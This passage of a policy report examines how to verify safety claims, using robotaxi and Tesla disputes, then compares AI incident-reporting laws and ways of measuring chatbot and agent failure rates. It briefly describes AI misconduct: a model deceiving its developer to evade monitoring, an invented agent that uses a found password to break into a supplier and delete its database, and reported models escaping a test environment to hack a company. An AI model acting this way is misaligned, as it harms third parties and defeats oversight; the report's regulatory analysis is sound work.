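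Neither method shows whether the records are complete. If Facebook's academics had sent queries to the same faulty table, they would have received the same wrong answers. An assessor could test for completeness by planting known cases, with the company's agreement. For example, testers could use ordinary accounts to produce 200 conversations that clearly meet the definition of a failure, without telling the staff who maintain the logs. If a query later finds only 150 of them, the system is missing about a quarter of failures of that kind.

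Secure access also doesn't settle what the assessor may publish. METR saw much of Anthropic's confidential evidence, but readers didn't. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a particular problem for AI because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might escape human control. When a financial auditor reports that accounts meet a known standard, readers know roughly what that means. An AI assessor's verdict depends much more on judgement, which other researchers can't examine without the evidence.

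Some secrets lose their value over time, so delaying their release is often better than redacting them permanently. A company could withhold details of how to bypass its safeguards until it has fixed the flaw, or withhold how much computing power a model used until it has released the next one. For secrets that stay valuable, someone outside the company should decide whether a redaction is justified. NHTSA's chief counsel already has that power over crash reports, but Tesla's redactions show that the power does little for outsiders if the agency rarely uses it.

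## How a dispute is settled, step by step

Access to a company's records settles little if the company and its critics use them to answer different questions. Eight steps can turn the quarrel into a calculation that both sides can check, and the first two should be on paper before anyone counts anything:

1. State both claims as answers to one question.
2. Fix the event definition, the period and the software version.
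3. Match the two lists of failures case by case.
4. Agree on the exposure.
5. Rebuild the baseline.
6. Report a result under each assumption still in dispute.
7. Name the evidence that would change the result.
8. Decide what happens in the meantime.

### An invented case

Suppose a robotaxi company says its cars had 12 failures in 40 million trips between January and June. That is 0.3 per million trips, compared with 0.5 for human taxi drivers. Researchers publish 30 cases from news stories, complaints and court files, and call the cars dangerous.

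"Dangerous" could mean that the cars hurt people more often than human drivers do, or that they have a fault nobody should tolerate, however rarely it causes harm. Only the first meaning conflicts with the company's claim. The two sides therefore agree to ask whether, from January to June, these cars sent people to hospital less often per trip than human taxi drivers in the same cities. The company says they did, and the researchers say they didn't.

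They define a failure as a crash that sent someone to hospital, with the automation on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. All software versions count, because the company's claim covered all of them. Two reviewers apply these rules to every case without knowing which side supplied it. All 12 of the company's cases qualify, as do 20 of the researchers' 30. Of the other ten, four happened before January, three sent nobody to hospital, two happened while a person was driving, and one is a duplicate.

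Of the 20 that remain, eight match cases on the company's list. The joint list therefore has

$$12 + 20 - 8 = 24 \text{ failures, or } \frac{24}{40} = 0.6 \text{ per million trips}$$

Human drivers would have had 20 at the baseline rate, so the 24 confirmed cases are enough to refute the company's claim to beat the baseline. Capture-recapture estimates the total, including failures on neither list, at 12 × 20 / 8 = 30, or 0.75 per million. Unlike the confirmed count, that estimate depends on the two lists being independent.

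The reviewers then check what the 40 million trips include. If the company left out free rides for employees but counted crashes during them, its rate would be too high. With 24 failures, the company would need to find more than eight million omitted trips to bring the rate below 0.5 per million, and in this case it finds none.

The company's best objection is that the baseline may be too low, because the researchers searched newspapers and court files for the company's failures but took the figure for human drivers from police records alone. If police records miss one such crash in six, the true human rate is 0.6, the same as the company's. If they miss one in three, it is 0.75. The reviewers therefore have to search just as hard for human taxi drivers' crashes, in the same kinds of source. In this example, they do so and find that the police had recorded practically all of them, so the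 baseline stays at 0.5.

The company still disputes five of the researchers' cases. It says that three lack hospital records and that the other two are crashes already on its own list under different dates.

| Assumption | Failures | Per million trips | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's list alone | 12 | 0.30 | 40% lower |
| Joint list | 24 | 0.60 | 20% higher |
| Joint list without the three cases | 21 | 0.53 | 5% higher |
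| Joint list with two more matches | 22 | 0.55 | 10% higher |
| Joint list with both changes | 19 | 0.48 | 5% lower |
| Joint list plus estimated hidden failures | 30 | 0.75 | 50% higher |

The company gets back below the baseline only by winning both arguments, and then only just.

A service exactly as safe as human drivers would average 20 failures and, by chance, have 24 or more about 21% of the time, so the joint list doesn't show that the cars are worse than people. The company's own list didn't show that they were better either, because even if it had been complete, 12 failures would fit any true rate from about 0.15 to 0.52 per million, a range that includes the human rate.

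Both sides can now write down what would change the result, which makes it harder for either to change the test later. The company would have to disqualify five of the 24 cases. The researchers would have to confirm six more failures, because a total of 30 would put the whole 95% interval above the 20 expected from human drivers. The capture-recapture estimate of 30 doesn't meet that requirement, since six of those failures are only inferred.

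If the company replies that an April update fixed the problem, that is a new claim, and it has to be tested using only the failures and trips with the updated software. Suppose the updated software made 20 million trips and had six of the 24 failures. That is 0.3 failures per million trips, but a service no better than human drivers would have six or fewer failures in that many trips about 13% of the time by chance.

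### Who can force each step

A company whose safety statistic makes it look good has little reason to go through these steps voluntarily. Several public bodies can require some of them, but each body answers a different question.

| Body | What it decides | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Does the vehicle have a safety defect? | Lists of failures, software versions, mileage |
| NTSB | Why did this accident happen? | Detailed records of one accident |
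| Advertising regulator | Is the marketing misleading? | The evidence behind a claim |
| Court | Is this company liable for this injury? | Data, documents and testimony relevant to the case |
| Approval body | May this system go on the road? | Whatever it needs before saying yes |

NHTSA can help most with the second, third and fourth steps. Federal law lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", and NHTSA says that in an investigation it can use this power to request mileage. It began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and Tesla recalled the system in 2023 to improve its warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA is now investigating whether that recall was enough. It had four open investigations into Autopilot and FSD in May 2026, according to Reuters, including one into dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights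 or turned into oncoming traffic.

NHTSA can find a defect without deciding whether FSD is seven times safer than human driving. It said marketing was beyond the scope of its 2026 review of crash reporting. Senator Markey's office argued in its letter that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. That is a good reason for NHTSA to check the statistics itself, because it already uses crash data to judge whether carmakers have designed for foreseeable misuse.

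The NTSB investigates one accident at a time. Under its party system, it invites companies and agencies with relevant knowledge to supply engineers and data, and it excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the conclusions. Parties also agree not to publish information from the investigation without permission. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, for breaking that rule, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

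This method can uncover causes that no list of failures contains, such as a remote assistant telling a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. It provides little evidence of how often such things happen, and the NTSB can only recommend changes.

The Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy on substantiation is the rule that best fits the invented company's claim. It requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, which for safety claims generally means competent scientific evidence. The FTC could therefore ask Tesla for the data and method behind its multiples. By May 2026, the FTC had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

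California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, has acted against Tesla over its wording rather than its statistics. It began investigating the company's marketing in 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge agreed, and wrote in a passage quoted by The Daily Dot that what "Full Self-Driving Capability" led people to believe was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

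The department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

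Tesla has nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling, heise online reports in *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. According to EVMagz, Tesla argues in its complaint that the department never proved that consumers thought the cars could drive without supervision. The case concerns product names and descriptions of what the cars can do, so the court's decision won't show whether Tesla's crash statistics are right.

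### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent to look for a dropped phone. He said he was using Autopilot. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood by his parked truck. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

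The plaintiffs struggled to get the crash data, even with a court's backing. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024 they recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker working for them found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

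Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along. An engineer on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla probably deleted the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

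Once they had the snapshot, both sides agreed on what the cameras had recorded but disagreed about who was responsible. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the images showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

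Other crashes matter much less in a trial than in a statistical comparison. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that earlier crashes are admissible only if they are "substantially similar" to the one in the case. Bloom admitted three crashes that she thought met this test, eight that Tesla had acknowledged, and, under a looser version of the test, others from an NHTSA report. She told jurors to treat them as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer a defect from them. A jury might similarly treat the researchers' 20 cases in the invented dispute as evidence that the company had warnings, but not as evidence of how often its cars fail.

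A company's safety claims can also count against it without anyone checking whether they are true. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defective product: whether it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Bloom let jurors hear Elon Musk's general statements about Autopilot because they could help show what consumers expected. Tesla objects that McGee never heard them.

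Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Based on Tesla's figure of $42.3 million in compensatory damages, the reduced punitive damages would be about $127 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

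Few disputes produce this much public evidence. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister say they turned down a confidential offer. If they had accepted, the public might never have learned about the snapshot.

### Approval in the Netherlands

An approval body has an advantage over the others because the company can't start without its permission. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. Landes reports in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators its own safety figures and quoted its multiple of seven to the Swedes. The RDW says it ran its own road and track tests, but it has published no analysis of crash rates.

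Tests like these can show whether a car stops at red lights or detects that its driver has looked away, but they can't measure how often rare crashes happen. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one major collision per five million miles would take 15 million miles without one. The RDW may have ignored Tesla's multiple, in which case the errors in it did no harm, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

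A regulator could avoid that uncertainty by making approval conditional on regular reports of collisions and mileage, broken down by road type and software version. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council wants Tesla to give a university its data to check independently. The RDW is now seeking approval across the EU, so other countries can ask for both the regular reports and the independent check.

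### Who has to prove it?

In the invented case, the company didn't show that its cars are safer than human drivers, and the researchers didn't show that the cars are less safe. What happens next depends on who had the burden of proof.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. The company chose to make the claim, profits from it, and is the only one with the complete list of trips. If critics had to prove everything, a company could protect itself by collecting less data.

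But allegations are easy to make, and no company can prove that its system will never fail in a particular way. A company that had to disprove every viral video would have little time for anything else. The Chamber of Commerce adds that large awards like the one in Benavides will discourage manufacturers from offering new safety features. That is a serious worry if courts punish a company for adding a feature that reduces injuries overall. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that how far companies must go to make their products foolproof is an old question. The Chamber's worry is a much weaker objection to demanding evidence for an advertised number, because a company can avoid that demand by not advertising the number.

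Separating the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides, as lawyers do, removes much of the difficulty. Critics should first produce verified cases that meet a published definition. The company should then have to produce its own list of cases and its exposure figures, since nobody else can. If the evidence is still inconclusive, whoever made a claim should stop making it. The invented company would have to stop advertising that its cars are safer than human drivers, and the researchers would have to stop saying that they are less safe.

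Punishment should require more than compensation does. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For compensation, its law can instead favor the injured person. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017, and kept a presumption that can help plaintiffs prove a defect.

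A burden to produce evidence has little effect unless companies are penalised for ignoring it. The family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a Tesla has asked a Florida court for a sanction that would end the case, saying the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). But missing records aren't always unfavourable to the company. Tesla told the Benavides jury that the snapshot it had failed to produce was "amazingly helpful" to its defence.

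Under a milder rule, reviewers would fill each gap with the least favourable plausible value. Suppose the invented company refused to document its trips, and its public statements supported only 30 million trips. The reviewers would put its rate at 0.8 per million instead of 0.6. A company with a better true figure could correct the estimate at any time by releasing its records.

### What to do in the meantime

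Somebody has to make the interim decision first, even though it is last on the list, because matching cases and rebuilding a baseline can take months and the cars keep driving in the meantime. Pausing them, as Austin's school district requested, can cause injuries if human drivers take over the trips, so the decision depends on how likely the alarm is to be right.

Suppose most of the researchers' 30 unchecked cases happened at night in heavy rain, and the company makes two million such trips every three months. The cars' failure rate on these trips is four per million if the researchers are right and 0.5 per million if they are wrong. Human taxi drivers, who would take over the trips, have 1.5 failures per million.

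| | Failures if the cars keep driving | Failures if people take over | Effect of a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm is right | 8 | 3 | 5 fewer |
| Alarm is false | 1 | 3 | 2 more |

If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is right, the pause breaks even when

$$5p = 2(1-p) \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

The regulator can therefore justify pausing these trips without proof, or even a better-than-even chance, but it needs more than one ambiguous video. Stopping the whole service would be much harder to defend, because nobody has alleged a problem in the conditions where most of the company's trips take place. The calculation leaves out lost income and stranded passengers, which would raise the threshold, and the possibility that some passengers would stay at home, which would lower it.

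A rushed fix has its own risks. The plaintiffs in Benavides argued that the car should have braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber of Commerce replies that such a feature would sometimes brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind might not stop in time. Making that kind of change because of a mistaken failure report would introduce this danger when there was no real fault to fix.

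California's 60-day deadline was an interim measure that Tesla could easily meet by changing its marketing. The drawback was that a name the state considered misleading could stay in use a little longer. That delay was reasonable in a dispute about a name, but it would be a poor choice if a car might be injuring people every week.

A complete pause also stops new evidence from coming in. Even if the cars went back on the road, it would take two million trips without a failure, or three months of normal service, to show that they fail less often than human drivers on rainy nights. So the regulator should not wait for a new crash rate before deciding whether to lift the pause. Reviewers could check the 30 existing cases against the company's logs and video within weeks. A company that believes the alarm is false can shorten the pause by handing over those records at once.

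## Incident-reporting laws for frontier AI models

Regulators need reports of a system's failures to decide whether to pause it. US carmakers have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Similar duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, began in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. California's rules cover far fewer failures than the crash-reporting rules. A driverless-car company must report a crash if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. If nobody is hurt, California generally requires an AI developer to report damage only if it exceeds $1 billion.

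### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
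- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

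Deception is reportable even if it harms nobody, so it is the law's only requirement to report something like a near miss.

The developer has 15 days to report the incident after "discovering" it, but the law doesn't define "discovering". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, whereas the crash order requires some updates.

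Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller developers must also report but face no such penalty. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can therefore challenge some safety claims in court, but not a claim about how rarely a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which this ban wouldn't cover.

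The public can't request the incident reports under California's public-records law, but the state will produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Only a few companies train models this large, so a summary of one or two incidents may have to leave out almost everything useful to avoid identifying the companies involved. Members of the public can also file reports through the state's portal, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives no count of reports received. No regulator appears to have published an incident report under any of the laws described here.

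SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but it is weaker on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A year after the law passed, Ziosi wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needed to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reached the government.

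New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to SB 53, but the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it requires reports within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for later ones is $3 million. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The insurance publisher IRMI explains that a company harmed by a model can't sue under the act. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

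### Two sets of rules in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The report is due once the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. That limit is shortened to 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

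Article 73 has little practical effect yet. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

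Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying duty applies to Meta too. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path. Each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary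 and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

None of the dated commitments requires a company to report an incident or publish what its auditor finds. An auditor with access to internal logs could discover incidents that a company had failed to report under other rules. That would be more checking than California has arranged. Whether auditors find such incidents depends on what the companies ask them to examine.

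The federal government has also tried to discourage state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a December 2025 executive order that threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden these laws.

California could voluntarily give up part of its role. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document in place of its own reporting requirement. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict, but it doesn't have to require that California receive any reports. The accord couldn't currently substitute for California's requirement because it sets no standard for reporting incidents.

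### How the rules compare with crash reporting

The accord is missing from this table because it requires no incident reports.

| | Crash order | California and New York | EU code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash with automation on in the last 30 seconds | Death or injury in set circumstances, catastrophe, or dangerous deception | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Serious harm from a high-risk system |
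| Is an allegation enough? | Yes | Apparently not | No, but reasonable suspicion is | No, but a reasonable likelihood is |
| Deadline | 5 days or monthly | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Near misses | No | Only dangerous deception | Only as background to an incident | No |
| Exposure data | No | No | No | No |
| Publication | Each report, monthly | California: yearly summary from 2027 | Not by default | Not by default |
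| Confidentiality | Company may ask to withhold three fields | California: whole report | Whole report | Whole report |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Set by each country |
| Checking | Police files, news, complaints, audits | No routine audits in California | AI Office can demand documents | National authorities can investigate |

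Like the crash order, the AI rules do not require exposure data, in this case the number of conversations or tasks a model handled. A rise in reports could therefore just reflect heavier use.

### One invented incident

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reconcile its orders with a supplier's records. The agent finds a password in an old file, logs into the supplier's system without permission and deletes the order database to clear an error. The supplier loses two days of trade worth $4 million, but nobody is hurt.

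California's law would not require a report. The loss is 0.4% of the state's property threshold, and the other provisions require either deception of the developer or an injury. Hiding the deletion from the supplier would not change this. The incident might qualify if the agent falsified the logs its developer uses to monitor it and the developer accepted that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The result is probably the same in New York, where the definition is close to California's.

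Article 73 wouldn't apply even after the postponed rules take effect, because an ordinary office agent isn't a high-risk system. The EU code would probably require a report within five days if the developer has signed it and treats the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the developer decides that first, and could argue that a $4 million loss isn't serious. The White House accord requires nothing. By contrast, a company whose driverless car did $4 million of damage to an empty building would have to include it in its crash reports.

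In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This would be an improvement, and the word "could" might bring in some failed attempts. But the wording is about confidential information, so an agent that wiped a database without reading it might still not be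 covered. A better definition would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system and any damage to one.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Meanwhile the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A four-item incident report wouldn't have replaced the subpoena, but it would have guaranteed the state an account of the hack even if OpenAI had preferred not to disclose it.

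### Reports from outsiders

In the hypothetical incident, the supplier would probably notice the damage before the agent's developer did. Researchers also find flaws before they cause harm. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a system to break a safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm. An incident is an event that has caused harm.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies handle outsiders' reports of flaws much less well than the software industry handles reports of security bugs. It proposes a standard flaw report, company programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect good-faith testers, and a shared system for reporting a flaw to everyone it affects, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too.

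Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in a follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI*. They first surveyed 12 existing channels for reporting flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many asked for the model's name but not its version or whether the person had used it through a website or another product. Developers said they needed those details to fix a flaw. Only one channel had guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

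FLARE-AI is a form for reporting AI flaws. Reporters first describe the kind of problem they found, and their answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can download the report and keep it private, or send it in a standard format to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the form should suit the people who receive the reports. The form doesn't oblige them to reply or fix anything. The reports also can't show how common a flaw is, because ten people may report the same prompt while nobody reports a worse one.

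Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor accept or collect cases about any company's systems. *Whose Risks Count?* warned that such databases depend on media coverage. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in each of two years, and journalists cover 2% of them in the first and 6% in the second. A database built from news stories would grow from 20 incidents to 60, even though the number of actual incidents hadn't changed. The databases are still useful for finding examples, and comparing them with companies' reports could help estimate how many incidents companies miss. But that requires matching individual cases, which outsiders can't do with California's anonymised summary.

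### What AI laws could borrow

The crash order's broad definition of notice would improve AI incident reporting more than a shorter deadline. Suppose all the rules covered the database deletion. The supplier complains to the developer on 1 April, engineers find logs on 20 April suggesting the agent deleted the database, and they confirm this on 10 May.

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Report due |
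|---|---|---|
| Crash order's five-day rule | The complaint | 6 April |
| EU code | Reasonable suspicion | 25 April |
| New York | The developer's determination | 13 May |
| California | "Discovering" the incident, if that means confirming it | 25 May |

New York's 72-hour limit produces a later report than the EU's five-day limit. Under the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A slow investigation would delay the deadline further. California's deadline could fall as early as 16 April if a court treated the complaint itself as discovery of the incident.

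AI laws would need a narrower version of the allegation rule, though. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 50,000 alleges harm in a given month, its developer would have to file 10,000 reports that month. NHTSA expects fewer reports than that from the whole car industry in a year. The rule should therefore cover allegations of specific, checkable events, such as an agent entering an outside system, deleting records or moving money without permission. The complaint should also come from someone the developer can identify and contact. Anonymous tips can still go to the regulator.

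A fixed reporting form transfers easily to AI. It should at least add the model version, how people were using it, what it was allowed to do, how the developer learned of the incident, and how many people or organisations it affected. The last item matters because one fault can affect many users at once. If an update makes an agent delete files for 3,000 customers, counting that as one incident understates the harm, but counting it as 3,000 makes one mistake look like many.

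AI incident-reporting laws should also adopt the practice of publishing each report by default, after a delay if necessary. Without individual reports, outsiders can't tell whether two sources describe the same event or whether a company has used an unusually narrow definition. Publication would achieve much less if developers could redact their narratives as freely as Tesla does in its crash reports.

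### Burden, security and overreporting

Companies can fairly object that AI incidents take longer to investigate than crashes. NHTSA assumes a crash report takes two hours. If an AI report took 40 hours and a developer had to file 1,000 a year, the total at NHTSA's labour cost of $126.29 an hour would be about $5 million, or 1% of revenue for the smallest company that California treats as large. That would be noticeable but not prohibitive. It could be prohibitive for a small developer, so a monthly list of minor incidents would be more sensible than a full report on each.

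Differing state laws make incident reporting more expensive without adding much information. A single federal form would be better for everyone, as long as it were as strict as the state forms it replaced and state regulators could see the answers.

Security is a stronger reason not to publish incident reports than not to require them. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a supplier could help criminals do the same, and a government collection of such accounts would attract hackers. California's legislature gave this as its reason for keeping reports secret. But the date, the model, the type of event and the size of the loss seldom help an attacker. A regulator could publish those details promptly and withhold the method until the developer and the supplier had fixed the weakness.

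Overreporting is a real danger if a company can be fined for omitting an incident but not for reporting too many. Officials could then miss a serious report among thousands of trivial ones. Honest companies with good monitoring would also look worse than companies that detect little. Separating urgent reports from monthly ones, as the crash order does for driverless cars, would help officials find the serious ones. Comparing companies fairly would require an audit of how well each one looks for incidents, which the accord's auditors could do if their contracts allow it. At present, California is much more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

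### Harms that don't look like crashes

Better rules would still miss many failures because, unlike a crash, harm from a model may have no definite time or place and no visible damage. Someone who follows a model's bad medical advice may tell nobody or never learn that it was bad. A programmer may install model-written code with a security hole that an attacker exploits eight months later. Under the crash order, regulators can ask whether automation was on in the 30 seconds before impact, but nobody can say in general how long after a conversation a harm should still count.

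Cause is also harder to establish. If a person in distress talks to a chatbot for weeks and then hurts themselves, the chatbot may have made things worse, made no difference, or delayed the harm. The full conversation would help, but an investigator would still have to guess what the person would have done without the chatbot. Regulators would overstate the harm if they counted every such case as a failure, but they would receive almost no reports if the law required proof of causation first.

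For these harms, a reporting law should cover what the model did rather than what happened afterwards. A reviewer can often judge from a transcript whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm, even if nobody can determine what effect it had. But users seldom report such conversations, and some welcome the answers that harm them. Measuring how often these conversations occur therefore requires a sample of all conversations, including those nobody reported.

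## Estimating failure rates for chatbots and AI agents

Calculating a failure rate from a sample of conversations requires choosing a unit to divide by. For cars, the usual unit is the mile. A chatbot's developer can report failures per user, per conversation or per message, and the choice can make the same failures look rare or common.

### What replaces the mile

Suppose a chatbot gives 6,000 dangerous answers in a week, in 3,000 conversations with 2,000 people, all of whom are in crisis.

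| Divide by | Total for the week | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 million | 6,000 | 0.0015% |
| Conversations | 50 million | 3,000 | 0.006% |
| Users | 10 million | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Conversations with someone in crisis | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

The last rate is 2,000 times the first. The rate per answer also depends on how much people chat about other things. If users sent twice as many trivial messages, it would halve even if the chatbot responded to people in crisis exactly as before. The last row is the best measure of how the chatbot responds to people in crisis, and it corresponds to counting how often a car passes a stopped school bus. But somebody has to find all the relevant conversations, including those in which the chatbot didn't detect a problem.

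A rate per user also needs a time period. If 0.02% of users get a dangerous answer each week and different people are affected each week, about 1% will get one within a year. If the same people are affected every week, the yearly figure is still 0.02%.

For AI agents, the main choice is whether to measure failures per task or per hour of work. An agent that fails once every 1,000 hours will fail in 0.1% of one-hour tasks but in about 2% of 20-hour tasks. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic investigated in 2026, single runs lasted up to about 34 hours.

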